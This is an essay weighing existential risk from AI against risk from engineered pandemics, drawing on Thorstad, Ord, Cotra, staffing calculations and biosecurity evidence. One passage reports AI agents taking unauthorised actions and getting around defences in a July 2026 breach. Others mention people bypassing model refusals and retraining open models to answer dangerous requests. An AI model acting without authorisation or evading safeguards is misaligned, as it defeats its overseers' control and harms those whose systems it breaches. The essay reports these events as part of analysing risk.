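Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, replied in the comments on Harris's *Summary* (2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper. He said standard economic models predict accelerating growth even when ideas get harder to find, provided AI can do most useful work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive and that his paper was about intelligence, not the economy.

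Progress can speed up even as research gets harder. Suppose AI systems do all AI research, and each doubling of their ability also doubles the research they do per month. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, the first might take 12 months, the next 9, and the third just under 7. All later doublings would happen within four years of the start. But if each takes three times as much research as the last, the first three doublings would take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress would slow down.

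The history of computer chips could support either side. Thorstad cites an estimate that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times. Each doubling therefore needed only about 14% more research than the one before. If doubling chip capacity also doubled an AI system's ability to do research, progress would accelerate. If it took ten doublings of capacity to double that ability, each doubling of ability would need almost four times as much research as the last, and progress would slow. The break-even point is about five doublings of capacity. This calculation is simplified, since AI also improves through better software and data, but it shows that Sevilla and Thorstad's disagreement depends on how much extra chip capacity improves AI's ability to do research, which nobody has measured well.

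Research could also speed up dramatically without reaching a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a singularity occurs only if the durations of all the rounds of improvement add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Rounds lasting two years, one year, six months and so on, each half as long as the last, add up to four years. If the rounds instead last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total duration grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are.

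This helps Thorstad's argument, because any step that always takes at least a month, such as training a new model, would rule out a singularity. But that isn't very reassuring, since a system whose ability doubled every month would still be 4,096 times as capable after a year.

Another commenter on Harris's summary thought the bottleneck argument proved too much, because bottlenecks hadn't stopped people from building machines that beat every human at chess. He also asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, would change Thorstad's mind. Harris supported Thorstad on one point, saying that even if AI made the economy grow ten times faster, someone would still have to show that AI could overpower people.

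Newer arguments for AI risk are meant to work without the singularity. Thorstad welcomes this but thinks they face extra difficulties. If powerful AI arrives slowly, rivals and governments have more time to react. If it is less powerful, proponents have to explain how skills such as hacking or persuasion could destroy humanity when even all the world's nuclear weapons probably couldn't. And if it is far away, today's safety research may not apply to it, and later generations may be better able to deal with the problem.

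These are good reasons to lower an estimate of the risk from AI, but they don't show whether that risk is lower than the risk from pathogens. The third difficulty is less serious if powerful AI is likely to arrive soon.

Thorstad has another objection to longtermist work on either danger. He said on Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that longtermists usually need risk to be high now but fall later by a factor of 10,000 or more. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, so preventing one catastrophe would save much less than longtermists hope. Many of them reply that advanced AI would make later centuries safe, but Thorstad says this is the singularity again under another name. His objection weakens the longtermist case for biosecurity as much as the case for AI safety. But anyone who accepts the reply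 has another reason to focus on AI.

### Ord's and Cotra's estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Together these make up most of his 1 in 6 total for all risks, a figure given in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*.

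On these estimates, AI is three times as dangerous as pandemics. But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure alone is three times too high, the two risks are equal. If the pandemic figure is also three times too low, pandemics are three times as dangerous as AI. If instead the AI figure is three times too low and the pandemic figure three times too high, AI is 27 times as dangerous as pandemics. The same post points out that Ord doesn't say exactly which kinds of AI disaster his estimate covers.

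Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, sees a larger gap. In October 2025, *Ajeya's Quick takes* put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, which makes the risk from AI about 7 to 30 times as large. On these estimates, AI would remain the larger risk even if someone who doubted an intelligence explosion cut its figure by two-thirds, to 7–10%. The same cut to Ord's AI estimate would leave AI level with engineered pandemics.

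Both sets of numbers are judgements by people inside the community, and Cotra says she is largely deferring to a colleague on the biological figure. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also ranked AI as the greater danger, but gave far lower estimates for both. *Critical review of The Precipice* is among the critiques that also argue that neither AI nor engineered pandemics is nearly as risky as Ord thinks.

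### How many people should work on each?

Some effective altruists have used such estimates to judge whether too many people work on AI. In an older comparison, someone who worked in biosecurity noted that 4.5 times as many engaged effective altruists worked on AI alignment (18%) as on biosecurity (4%). He concluded that more people should move into biosecurity, since by Ord's estimates AI is only three times as risky as pandemics.

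Ord's ratio would split the 22% of members working on either problem into 16.5% on AI and 5.5% on biosecurity. Cotra's lowest ratio would split them into about 19% and 3%, and her highest into about 21% and less than 1%. The same staffing therefore seems to put too many people on AI if Ord is right, and too few if Cotra is right.

Dividing people in proportion to risk is only a rough rule, because the best division depends on how quickly extra people become less useful. If the two problems are equally easy to work on, and doubling the staff on either one halves what the next person can achieve, then proportional staffing is exactly right, because moving someone from one problem to the other would gain nothing. If usefulness falls more slowly than that, the larger risk should get more than its proportional share of people, and if it falls faster, the split should be closer to even.

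| What the next person achieves after a field doubles | Best staffing ratio if AI is 3 times as risky | If AI is 7 times as risky | If AI is 30 times as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% as much as before | 9 to 1 | 49 to 1 | 900 to 1 |
| Half as much | 3 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 30 to 1 |
| A quarter as much | 1.7 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |

So a ratio of 4.5 could be too high or too low on either set of estimates. The calculation also leaves out people working on these problems outside effective altruism, and any difference in how easy the problems are to solve. If the average biosecurity worker could remove three times as large a share of the risk in their field as the average AI safety worker could in theirs, that alone would cancel out Ord's ratio.

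### Where should the next person go?

Cotra considered AI much more important than biosecurity overall, but she thought that a number of generalists, people who are good at operations, writing or analysis, should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She considered biosecurity much more neglected, with plenty of practical work that "could take a big bite out of the problem", such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing ways to sterilise air and surfaces. She thought engineers and physical scientists might be especially well suited to it, and admitted that biosecurity wasn't her field.

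Her advice makes sense because a person chooses between two jobs, not between two whole problems. The midpoints of Cotra's ranges are a 25% risk from AI and a 2% risk from biology. At those figures, someone should switch to biosecurity if the share of biological risk they could remove is more than 12.5 times the share of AI risk they could remove. By rough tallies, AI safety has about seven times as many staff as biosecurity. If doubling a field's staff halves what the next person achieves, biosecurity's smaller size gives it about a sevenfold advantage. The remaining factor of about 1.8 would have to come from better projects or a better fit, which is quite plausible for a mechanical engineer. At Cotra's highest ratio, 30, the remaining factor would be more than four.

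Ord gives some reasons to think biosecurity has unusually good projects. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, can detect a virus that nobody has seen before. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light can slow its spread without people having to change their behaviour. These measures would also help against ordinary diseases and would be of little use to an attacker. People in AI safety often find it harder to know whether they are helping, because a method for making a model obey its developers can also make the model more profitable and speed up the race to build the next one.

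The AI forecaster Eli Lifland objected that comparing risks of catastrophe leaves out much of what is at stake with AI. Cotra's figures might not include the benefits of a good outcome, the danger of AI-assisted coups, or the possibility of enormous suffering in a future without extinction. He also suggested, as a general rule, working on whatever will most shape the future, especially if it might arrive soon.

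Cotra replied that people who care about these issues and are well suited to working on them have a much stronger reason than most to stay in AI. But she said that most generalists in the field work on preventing AI takeover or ordinary misuse, which she considered fairly comparable with preventing a pandemic. This is a good reply about individual careers, but if the wider stakes are as large as Lifland suggests, a funder should count them when deciding how much AI safety work to pay for, whatever most of the current staff are doing.

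### Could a pathogen end humanity?

Thorstad's more basic reply to Cotra was that there was little evidence that biology posed an existential risk at all, and that he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what they were worried about. *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* notes that Ord put the risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times lower than his figure for engineered ones. Nearly all of Ord's estimate of pandemic risk therefore depends on what people might design in future.

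It would be very hard for a disease to cause human extinction. If 1,000 survivors in the right places could rebuild the population, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to prevent recovery. Some longtermists conclude that extinction from a pathogen is extremely unlikely. Others answer that survivors might never rebuild civilisation, or that whoever released the pathogen might also attack the survivors. This second group seldom describes specific scenarios that a sceptic like Thorstad could assess, because of biosecurity's norms of secrecy.

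Cotra's colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who gave her the biological figure she used, answered Thorstad with a public example, mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth uses one form of each. Scientists might eventually build a bacterium from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. In the worst case, it could spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

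Mirror life partly answers Thorstad's complaint, because he and other scientists can examine the idea openly. It also avoids the usual objection that a pathogen would run out of people to infect, since a bacterium in the soil doesn't need human hosts. But a possible route to extinction doesn't establish that the risk is 1–3%. Nobody is known to have built a mirror bacterium, and doing so would take great expertise. Snyder-Beattie called it an existential risk "if we were unprepared", so he seems to think preparation could reduce the danger substantially. If scientists agreed not to build mirror bacteria, they might remove much of the risk with little effort, which is another argument for putting the next person into biosecurity.

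### What have 2025 and 2026 added?

In 2024 Ord thought some developments in AI had made the classic argument less directly applicable. The leading systems had changed from game-playing agents to language models, which are trained on human writing and aren't agents by default. These models already contain a great deal of information about human values, so the problem had become how to make them act on those values. He thought their abilities might plateau near human level, because humans wrote the text they were trained on. He was more worried about competition, which had spread from a few laboratories to some of the largest companies in the world.

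The reassuring parts of this account have become less convincing. Developers have since turned language models into agents that use computers for long periods, and have given them much more of the trial-and-error training used in older game-playing systems. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress, and AI companies now openly plan to automate much of their own research. These developments make an old assumption behind the argument, that AI systems would help build their successors, look much less speculative than when Thorstad wrote his paper, though they don't prove that an intelligence explosion will happen.

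AI agents have also taken serious actions that nobody authorised. The OpenAI breach of July 2026 is direct evidence, unavailable in 2015, that AI systems can get around defences. It doesn't show that the agents wanted power or could have kept it, and breaking into a company is very far from ending humanity. The debate is now about how far such behaviour could go, rather than whether it can happen.

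The evidence on biology is more mixed. In a 2026 trial, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned about 150 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without language models. Participants attempted tasks similar to the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the main sequence of tasks, and the difference was not significant. The people with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out either a useful benefit or no benefit.

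The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn almost any novice into a competent virologist. It is weaker evidence about newer models, or about how much AI could help someone with laboratory training. A small improvement in what novices can do could also matter if millions of people have access to the models. Still, the trial gives more support to the specialists who say that practical laboratory skill is hard to replace than to those who expect an imminent wave of amateur bioweapons.

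### When AI helps to make the pathogen

If AI does make biological attacks easier, the two risks overlap, and comparing them requires deciding where to count the overlap. Cotra thought her 1–3% estimate probably included people using AI to design or release a pathogen, but not a hostile AI using one to take over. She acknowledged that this way of counting made AI look somewhat more important relative to biosecurity, because the same defences could help in both cases.

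Suppose AI takeover poses a 25% risk and pathogens released by people pose a 3% risk, which makes AI about eight times as dangerous. If a fifth of the takeover risk involves a pathogen and a third of the risk from people involves help from AI, then biological defences would address 8 percentage points of risk (3 plus 5), while making AI safe would address 26 (25 plus 1). The ratio falls from about eight to one to just over three to one, although the underlying risks haven't changed.

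The adjusted ratio probably overstates the value of biosecurity. An AI system that couldn't use a pathogen might find another way to attack, so blocking that route wouldn't remove the full 5 points. A terrorist group with one plan and a few trained members would find it harder to switch methods.

The overlap also affects which projects look most useful. An AI company can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding ways around these safeguards. Some biosecurity advocates expect the safeguards to fail eventually, because developers release open models not long after the best closed ones, and anyone with modest skills can retrain an open model to answer. These advocates would put more effort into respirators, clean air and early detection, which work whether or not the attacker had help from AI. If they are right, someone who thinks AI is by far the greater danger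 could still reduce that danger by working in biosecurity.
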